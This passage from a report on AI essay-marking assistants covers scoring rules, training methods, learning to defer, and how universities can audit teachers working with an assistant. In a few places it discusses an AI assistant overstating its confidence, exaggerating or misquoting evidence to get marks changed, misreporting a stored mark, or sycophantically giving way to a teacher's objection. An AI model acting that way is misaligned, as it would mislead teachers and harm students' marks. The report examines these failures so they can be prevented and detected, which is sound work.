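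For the forecast, the assistant gives a probability for every permitted mark instead of a single number. A scoring rule turns the forecast and the actual reference mark into a penalty. The rule is proper if reporting one's true probabilities always gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if any other report gives a higher one. A common example is the Brier score:

$$B = \sum_k (q_k - o_k)^2$$

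Here $q_k$ is the reported probability of mark $k$, and $o_k$ is 1 for the mark that the experts gave and 0 for every other mark. If the assistant's true probabilities are $p_k$, its expected penalty is

$$\sum_k p_k(1-p_k) + \sum_k (q_k - p_k)^2$$

The assistant can't change the first sum by reporting differently, and the second is zero only if it reports its true probabilities. Suppose only three marks are possible, and the assistant believes that the chances of 58, 65 and 72 are 20%, 50% and 30%:

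| Report | 58 | 65 | 72 | Expected Brier penalty | Expected reward for an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Certain | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Undecided | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The last column is for a simpler reward, in which the assistant draws one mark from its reported probabilities and earns 1 point if it matches the experts' mark. This reward encourages the assistant to report more certainty than it has. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts overconfidence from such a reward for the same reason.

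The Brier score's one weakness for marking is that it ignores how far a forecast mark is from the right one. If an essay deserves 72, a forecast that puts 60% on 65 and 40% on 72 gets a penalty of 0.72, and so does one that puts the 60% on 58 instead. The ranked probability score takes distance into account. For each mark on the scale, it compares the forecast chance of that mark or lower with what happened, then adds the squared differences. It is also proper, and it gives the first forecast a penalty of 0.36 and the second 0.72.

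A proper scoring rule can't make the assistant better at telling essays apart. But an honest forecast will at least cover a wide range of marks when the assistant is unsure, showing doubt that a single mark of 61 would leave out.

For the second part, the developer would compare the assistant's forecasts before and after a teacher's reply that adds nothing new, and penalise the squared difference. The penalty would not apply when the teacher first mentions the 72, because that is evidence. The penalty doesn't depend on the mark the essay deserves, so the developer can apply it to any number of essays that no expert has marked.

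The third part pays for flags according to what happens to the final mark. With the earlier assumptions, the university values preventing a serious error at two hours of a teacher's time, and rereading an essay takes ten minutes:

| Result of the flag | Reward in minutes |
|---|---|
| Teacher corrects a serious error | 120 − 10 = 110 |
| Teacher rereads the essay and keeps the mark | −10 |
| Teacher abandons a sound mark | −120 − 10 = −130 |
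| No flag | 0 |

At the earlier rates of correction and spoiling, a flag earns a positive reward on average when the chance of a serious error is above 21%, the same threshold as before. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) similarly proposes that an AI working with a person should recover what the person misses without degrading what they already know. An assistant might still learn to exaggerate its evidence to get more marks corrected, so it should earn nothing for a flag that misquotes or misdescribes the essay.

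Researchers have tested only parts of this objective. *ConfTuner* (2025) and *RL-ARC* (2026) use the Brier score to train models to state their confidence in answers, but neither trains them to forecast essay marks.

### How well the training methods work

Supervised training teaches a model to imitate examples, while reinforcement learning has it try several answers and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. *Beyond Score Prediction* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on marking, using a standard collection of 12,978 American school essays. Supervised training of an open model with 9 billion parameters gave a QWK of 0.784, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.802. The best result from prompting a model without training it was 0.506.

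Training that rewarded only accurate marks made the written feedback worse. The feedback's score on a 166-item checklist, which included whether it cited the essay accurately, fell from 0.698 before training to 0.561 after. Adding a reward for feedback raised the score to 0.840 without making the marks less accurate, but doubled the training time. Teachers check a disagreement by reading the assistant's reasons, so an assistant trained only to mark accurately could become worse at disagreeing.

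Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring*, rewarded each criterion's mark separately so that the model could learn which of its marks was wrong. Average QWK rose from 0.709 with supervised training to 0.718 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.726 with their method. On a second model, ordinary reinforcement learning gave no improvement. Both studies measured agreement with human marks, and neither tested how a model responds to a teacher who disagrees.

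Consistency training addresses that problem more directly, by teaching a model to answer the same way with and without a hint from the user. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) found that it made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of the method on multiple-choice questions, using two small models. All four reduced the influence of wrong hints, but they reduced the influence of right hints about as much.

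This is a fault in the assistant's best estimate, which should take the teacher's 72 into account, but not in its own mark, which should ignore the 72 anyway. The training always put the hint before the question. More worryingly for marking, the benefit shrank when the hint came after the answer options. With the hint at the very end, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. Teachers usually object after the assistant has read the essay, so training would have to include objections at that point.

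Learning to defer trains a system to decide which cases to leave to a person, based on how well the person and the machine each do on similar cases. The simplest version for marking uses only the machine's confidence. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) let a model mark short exam answers when it was confident and sent the rest to a human. On answers from a data-mining course, the model's marks had a QWK of 0.882 on the 35% it kept (only about 46 answers) and 0.535 on the rest. On school science questions, the best QWK for the answers it kept was 0.764.

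When a teacher marks every essay, the more useful decision is when to show them the assistant's assessment. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested this kind of choice on 324 chest X-rays in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*. The AI alone, radiologists alone and radiologists with the AI's help were each right about 92% of the time. A system that chose between the AI and unaided radiologists did no better. When it could also choose to give the radiologists the AI's help, accuracy rose to 97.5%. A version that chose based only on which disease was in question did equally well. An institution might therefore benefit a lot from a simple rule about which criteria the assistant comments on, though nobody has tested one.

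A separate marking model would avoid much of the training problem. It would read the essay and the mark scheme and store its probabilities, without ever seeing the teacher's mark or messages. A second model would talk to the teacher and report the stored result. If the teacher says the class had to answer only the first half, the second model would pass on that instruction and the marking model would mark the essay again. The second model should pass on only instructions that could apply to the whole class, because a message like "page 2 is excellent" would reveal the teacher's opinion to the marking model.

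The best evidence for this design comes from the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues on a related task, in which GPT-4.1 corrected nearly twice as many of another model's errors when it couldn't see that model's labels. In *GLiDE*, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) show that a separate model can also give well-calibrated probabilities. Their model chooses between listed options without writing out its reasoning and has a calibration error of 2%, although they did not test it on marking. The separation can't improve the marking, and the second model could still misreport the stored mark or flatter the teacher. But the separation protects the mark by design, so an institution should try it before paying for more elaborate training.

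### Learning a school's standards

An assistant may need to learn local standards. If a whole department marks 3 points above outside experts, that may be its agreed standard, whereas one teacher marking 3 points above the department is probably showing a personal bias. Comparing several teachers' marks on the same essays can distinguish the two, but one teacher's marks alone can't.

Measuring a teacher's generosity takes more essays than one might expect. If a teacher's errors have a standard deviation of 5 marks and a four-person panel's average has an error of 2.5, comparing their marks on ten essays gives an estimate with a typical error of 1.8 marks. If the teacher appears to be 3 marks too generous, the true figure could easily be much smaller or larger. Forty essays would halve the error. Statistical models can separate markers' severity from the quality of the work, and Uto cites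 earlier research that trained scoring models on marks adjusted in this way. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) recommends a simpler correction, which uses a small set of human-marked essays to estimate how harshly a model marks each criterion.

Training the assistant continuously on a teacher's corrections is risky because the teacher has usually seen the assistant's mark. The corrected mark is then anchored to the assistant's, so training on it would teach the assistant part of its own error. The training data should include only marks that teachers gave before seeing the assistant's.

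### Expert marking and simulated teachers

Marking every essay several times is expensive. If an essay takes 20 minutes to mark, four experts would need about 1,330 hours to mark 1,000 essays. A developer could instead train the marking model on many essays that have each been marked once, and pay a panel of four experts to mark 200 essays for calibration and testing, which would take about 270 hours. The single marks would have to come from many teachers, so that no one teacher's habits dominate. The panel could be larger where the stakes justify it. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) describes a collection of French essays with so many raters that none accounts for more than about 10% of a final score.

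The teachers' replies are harder to collect than the marks, so a developer will be tempted to simulate them. Raikote and colleagues used the known correct grades as the "teacher's" corrections, so their simulated teacher never made a mistake. Sun and colleagues found that choosing between the AI and an unaided radiologist gave no benefit on the collection with real readings from both, but improved accuracy on two collections where they had simulated the AI's performance. Those two collections were also larger, which may explain the difference.

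Real teachers also get tired and lose patience with false alarms. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) reports better accuracy from a system that tracks a person's recent decisions instead of assuming constant skill. An assistant trained with simulated teachers who are too diligent would raise too many flags. If the simulated teachers correct 60% of serious errors after a flag but real ones correct only 30%, the threshold for a worthwhile flag rises from 21% to 38%. The assistant would still flag marks between those two thresholds, and on average those flags would do more harm than good.

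## Auditing the assistant and the teacher together

Simulated teachers can't show whether real teachers catch the assistant's mistakes. To find out, a university has to compare real marks with independent ones, because the figures it already collects are easy to misread.

The override rate, the share of machine marks that teachers change, has the same weakness as the acceptance rate. The careful teacher and the trusting teacher in the earlier example each changed 12 marks in every hundred, but the careful one left about 2 wrong marks in place and the trusting one left 12. Both could appear to meet a legal duty of human oversight. A very low rate is just as ambiguous, because teachers who change 1% of marks may have an excellent assistant or may not be reading the essays. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking correction rates together with the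 reasons for corrections, the time reviewers spent and a review of individual cases.

Agreement between teachers and the machine is misleading if the teachers have already seen its mark. With the compressed machine from the earlier calculations, teachers who mark alone come within ten marks of it on 73% of essays. If they see its mark first and move their own 30% of the way towards it, the figure rises to 88%, even though the machine's marking hasn't changed.

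*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this inflation in an experiment with 410 online workers, who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. When the workers saw no suggestions, their majority labels included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, their majority labels included 81% to 87%. GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and wrongly added labels, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Some suggestions may have been good labels that unaided workers had missed, but we can't tell how many from agreement alone.

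Revising marks before comparing them also changes the agreement figure. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* calculated agreement from grades revised after a review, which changed eleven human grades and seven AI grades. Correcting mistakes is sensible, but a university that wants to know how two markers compare before a review should also report the original marks.

### How exam boards check examiners

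The seeds that exam boards use, which are pre-marked answers hidden among examiners' ordinary work, are a good model for an audit. Ofqual's *Exam marking: how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018) explains that senior examiners choose real answers before marking starts, agree a definitive mark for each and set a tolerance. Tes, a British education magazine, gives the example of a 20-mark question on which any mark from 13 to 16 counts as correct but 12 does not.

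An examiner whose marks fall outside the tolerance may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking, according to Rhead and colleagues. At WJEC, a Welsh exam board, an examiner who has been stopped discusses the problem with a senior colleague and must mark further test answers before returning to live marking. OCR, an English board, also checks the team leaders and principal examiners who supervise everyone else.

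These checks test one marker at a time. An audit of a teacher and an assistant must also show what each would have done without the other. It could run as follows:

1. The university chooses 200 scripts from an earlier run of the same assignment, covering the whole range of marks. Four experts mark each one independently to produce its reference mark.
2. It fixes the model, the prompt, the rule for raising flags and the tolerance, which here is five marks either side of the reference mark.
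3. It mixes the seeded scripts into teachers' ordinary marking. A random draw sends each script to two teachers, one who sees the machine mark and one who doesn't.
4. The assistant marks every script independently. It also records which of the unaided teachers' marks it would have flagged, but nobody sees those flags.
5. The university compares the reference mark with the mark from the teacher alone, the machine alone, and the teacher with the machine.

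Each teacher should mark some scripts with the machine mark and some without, so that one harsh teacher doesn't distort the comparison. The scripts should be assigned at random, because teachers might otherwise consult the assistant mainly about difficult essays, which would make it look harmful. Teachers should know that seeded scripts exist but not which ones they are. They may still read more carefully during an audit than usual, so the results will probably overstate how well they usually mark.

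A trial like this is feasible in a working course. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a semester-long randomised experiment in which some teaching assistants received an AI draft of their feedback after they had finished grading. Three course experts who had not taken part then compared pairs of feedback without knowing which had involved the AI. The trial tested feedback rather than marks, but an audit of marks would need similar arrangements.

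Fixing the settings in advance matters because a university that tries ten flagging rules on the same scripts and reports the best one will overstate how well that rule works. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) choose a rule for human review on one set of cases, freeze it, and test it on others. Their results also show why testing the machine alone is not enough. Two AI agents that audited clinical records had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% for GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for Sonnet 5. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

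### Results for 200 scripts

The invented results below count a mark as wrong if it is more than five marks from the reference mark.

| Machine mark | Scripts | Teacher alone wrong | Teacher with machine wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 120 | 40 | 24 |
| Wrong | 80 | 30 (20 in the machine's direction) | 50 (44 in the machine's direction) |
| All | 200 | 70 | 74 |

The under-reliance rate is the share of correct machine marks for which the teacher's final mark is wrong, here 24 out of 120, or 20%. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong machine marks for which the teacher's final mark is wrong in the same direction, here 44 out of 80, or 55%.

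As in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, neither rate means much without a baseline from people who worked unaided. In this table, unaided teachers were wrong in the machine's direction on 20 of the 80 scripts, or 25%. Seeing the machine mark therefore raised this rate by 30 percentage points. Where the machine was right, seeing its mark cut errors from 33% to 20%.

The assistant prevented 16 errors and caused 20, so teachers gave four more wrong marks with it than they would have alone. They would have produced the same table if they had copied the assistant's mark on two scripts in five, whether or not it was right. Even with an assistant that is no more accurate, teachers would make fewer errors than they do alone if they followed it as often as they do now when it is right, but less often when it is wrong.

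Chance could easily explain a net change of four scripts, since the margin of error is about 19 either way. The 30-point rise in over-reliance has a margin of about 14 points, so it is much firmer evidence. Both margins would be wider if a few teachers had marked most of the scripts.

The table also overstates how often everyone is wrong, because even the average of four experts has a typical error of about 2.5 marks. A teacher who is truly more than five marks out 32% of the time would appear to be so 37% of the time. Comparing the columns is safer than treating either as a true error rate. The university should also compare the average size of the errors, since the table treats a mark that is 6 out the same as one that is 16 out.

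The unseen flags show how well the assistant detects teachers' mistakes. Suppose that 15 of the 200 unaided marks were at least ten marks away from the reference mark, and that the assistant would have flagged 24 marks, including 9 of those 15. Then 9 of the 24 flags (38%) were justified, which is above the 21% threshold worked out earlier. The assistant would have flagged 9 of the 15 serious errors (60%). To learn how teachers respond to flags, the university has to show them some and store the mark each teacher gave before seeing the flag.

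A calibration curve shows whether the assistant's stated confidence is reliable. The university groups scripts by the chance the assistant gave of its mark being within five marks of the reference mark, then plots that chance against the share of scripts where it was. If the assistant gave a 90% chance for 50 scripts and was within five marks on 35 of them, the share is 70%, so it was overconfident on those scripts. The university should plot a second curve for the assistant's stated chance that the teacher's mark is seriously wrong.

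### Rare errors

Fifteen serious errors are too few for a precise estimate. If the assistant flagged 9 of them, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. To estimate a rate near 60% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the audit needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.1^2} \approx 92$$

serious errors. If 45 teacher's marks in every 1,000 are seriously wrong, finding 92 would take about 2,050 scripts. At 20 minutes a reading, four experts would need more than 2,700 hours to mark them all.

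Planting errors takes much less work. The university can give the assistant scripts whose correct marks are known, each with a wrong mark presented as the teacher's, such as a total that omits one criterion or a mark based on an essay missing its last two pages. This tests whether the assistant can detect those particular errors, but not how common they are in real marking, and invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

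### Changing one thing at a time

Some faults are easier to find by testing the assistant without a teacher. The university gives it versions of the same case that differ in only one respect, so any consistent difference in the marks must come from that change. The limits below are suggestions, and the university should set its own before it sees any results.

| What changes | What should happen | What counts as failure |
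|---|---|---|
| The teacher's mark is 10 above the reference mark, 10 below it, or absent | The assistant's own mark stays the same | The high and low versions differ by more than 1 mark on average |
| The teacher objects with or without a valid reason | Only the valid reason changes the mark, and only for the criterion it concerns | The mark moves after more than 5% of bare objections, or stays put after more than 10% of valid reasons |
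| The student's name | The mark stays the same | The average marks for two sets of names differ by more than half a mark |
| The dialect, with the same content | The assistant deducts no more than experts do | It deducts over 1 mark more than they do on average |

If the margin of error includes the limit, the assistant hasn't passed and the university needs more scripts. Running the same few scripts many times isn't a substitute, because it shows only how the assistant treats those scripts. For this reason, Kapetanovic and colleagues based their margins of error on their 20 texts, even though they made 100 calls for each model, text and setting.

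Suppose a high and a low teacher's mark each pulled an assistant's mark as strongly as the low scores in that experiment pulled GPT-4.1's score on one summary. The assistant's marks for the two versions would then differ by nearly five, and it would clearly fail. The university should also count changes of degree class, since a small shift can matter near a boundary. In the same experiment, the share of texts that Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated acceptable fell by 22 percentage points when it saw a low earlier score.

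The written reasons need checking too. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) found that giving a model a score for a piece of research could change the review it wrote as well as its own score. An assistant might keep its mark of 61 but write warmer comments after seeing a 72, and a teacher who read them would mistake them for an independent assessment.

When a teacher objects, the clearest evidence of whether the assistant gave way is its mark before and after the teacher's reply. It is hard to tell from the wording alone. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts classified what happened to models' claims after users disagreed, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.54. An automated judge agreed with a human about equally well (0.52).

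A test that varies students' names needs many essays. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave a child's essay a lower score when one word in the prompt described the student as "Black" instead of "White". This is worrying, but with a single essay the difference might be random. If the system removes names before marking, the test will show whether the removal works.

For dialect, an audit should add a step to the method of Jadhav and colleagues. Since a rewrite can lose some of the meaning, experts should also mark both versions, without knowing that the two are related. If the experts take off one mark and the assistant takes off four, the experts can't justify three of the assistant's deductions under the mark scheme.

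### Groups of students and parts of the scale

An overall figure can hide errors that cancel out. In the TOEFL study by Gayed, the model put 79.1% of Japanese speakers' essays and 76.5% of German speakers' essays in the official band, which looks close to equal treatment. But the figures within each band differed sharply:

| Official band | Japanese speakers | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 91.9% | 63.6% |
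| High | 51.6% | 85.6% |

The model's bias towards German speakers made it right more often about their best essays and wrong more often about their average ones. The university should therefore break results down by mark range within each group. Some of these subgroups will be very small (Gayed's data had only 15 low-band essays by German speakers), so an audit may need extra scripts from them.

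The final marks need the same breakdown. If teachers move 30% of the way towards the compressed machine's mark, their typical error falls from 5.0 marks to 4.2, but an essay that deserves 75 ends up about 3 marks too low on average. With other kinds of student work, the problem may be elsewhere on the scale, as *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* found with partly correct answers.

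Williamson recommends monitoring whether discrepancies between human and machine marks affect some groups of students more than others. If the assistant questions one group's high marks twice as often as another's without better grounds, those students have more chances to lose marks, even if each flag looks reasonable on its own.

### When to repeat the audit

A new version of a model may mark to a different standard. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and harshness changed in every pair, by as much as 133 points on the Brazilian exam's 1,000-point scale. A university that switched versions between two years could mistake this change for a decline in students' work. One model also became unavailable midway through the study, so a university can't count on keeping the version it has tested.

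Sunkavalli recommends keeping the assistant on one version where possible and regularly re-marking the same set of essays. Comparing marks on 20 essays detected four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest took about 100. Re-marking is easy enough to do every month and before each marking period. It would detect a change in harshness, but not a new tendency to give way to teachers, so the university should also rerun the tests that change one thing at a time.

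Changing a few words in a prompt can affect an AI's marking more than changing the model. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested models on a computer vision exam worth 35 marks. The best set-up had an average error of 1.64 marks, compared with an average gap of 2.61 between two human graders. But after a short instruction to be a strict grader was added, 14 of the 17 open models had an average error of at least 8 marks or stopped grading altogether. On a second exam, the instruction made ten models less accurate and seven more accurate, because those seven had been too generous.

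A university should repeat the full audit after any change to the model, the prompt or the way the machine mark is shown to teachers. It should also run its own audit before adopting an assistant that another university has approved, since Corsi and colleagues found that accuracy differed between institutions.

### Records, auditors and failed audits

The audit depends on records that a gradebook doesn't usually keep. For every script, the log should contain:

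- the versions of the model, prompt and mark scheme
- the assistant's own mark for each criterion, its stated confidence and its evidence
- the teacher's mark before seeing the machine mark, if there was one
- every flag, including those the system withheld, and the teacher's response
- the final mark, who decided it and why
- the time of each step

*Quality of marking*, a guide to the marking data that exam boards submit, requires a date and time only for the first mark. Later times also matter when teachers use an assistant, because they show whether the teacher marked the essay before or after seeing the assistant's mark, and how long the teacher spent on a flag.

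A university's assessment office could run the audit, with reference marks from experts outside the course, if it has the power to suspend the assistant. The supplier shouldn't run it, because its contract may depend on the result, and neither should the team that chose the assistant. The supplier also shouldn't train the assistant on the seeded scripts, or it may do better on them than on new work.

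The results describe how teachers and the assistant work together, but there is too little data on each teacher to rank them individually. If ten teachers share the 400 markings equally, each sees the machine mark on 20 scripts, and only about eight of those marks are wrong.

If the assistant fails, the university must also decide what to do about marks the assistant has already influenced. WJEC's senior staff choose between letting an examiner's marks stand, adjusting them across all or part of the range, and having a senior examiner re-mark the scripts. An adjustment would work if the assistant had been equally harsh to everyone and its marks had counted directly. If it had favoured a dialect or swayed some teachers more than others, people would have to re-mark the affected scripts instead.

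Williamson asks whether people would have to re-mark everything in the harder case of a bad machine mark that nobody can explain. A reasonable compromise is for people to re-mark a random sample without seeing the earlier marks, then re-mark all the scripts if the sample contains more errors than the university had agreed to accept.
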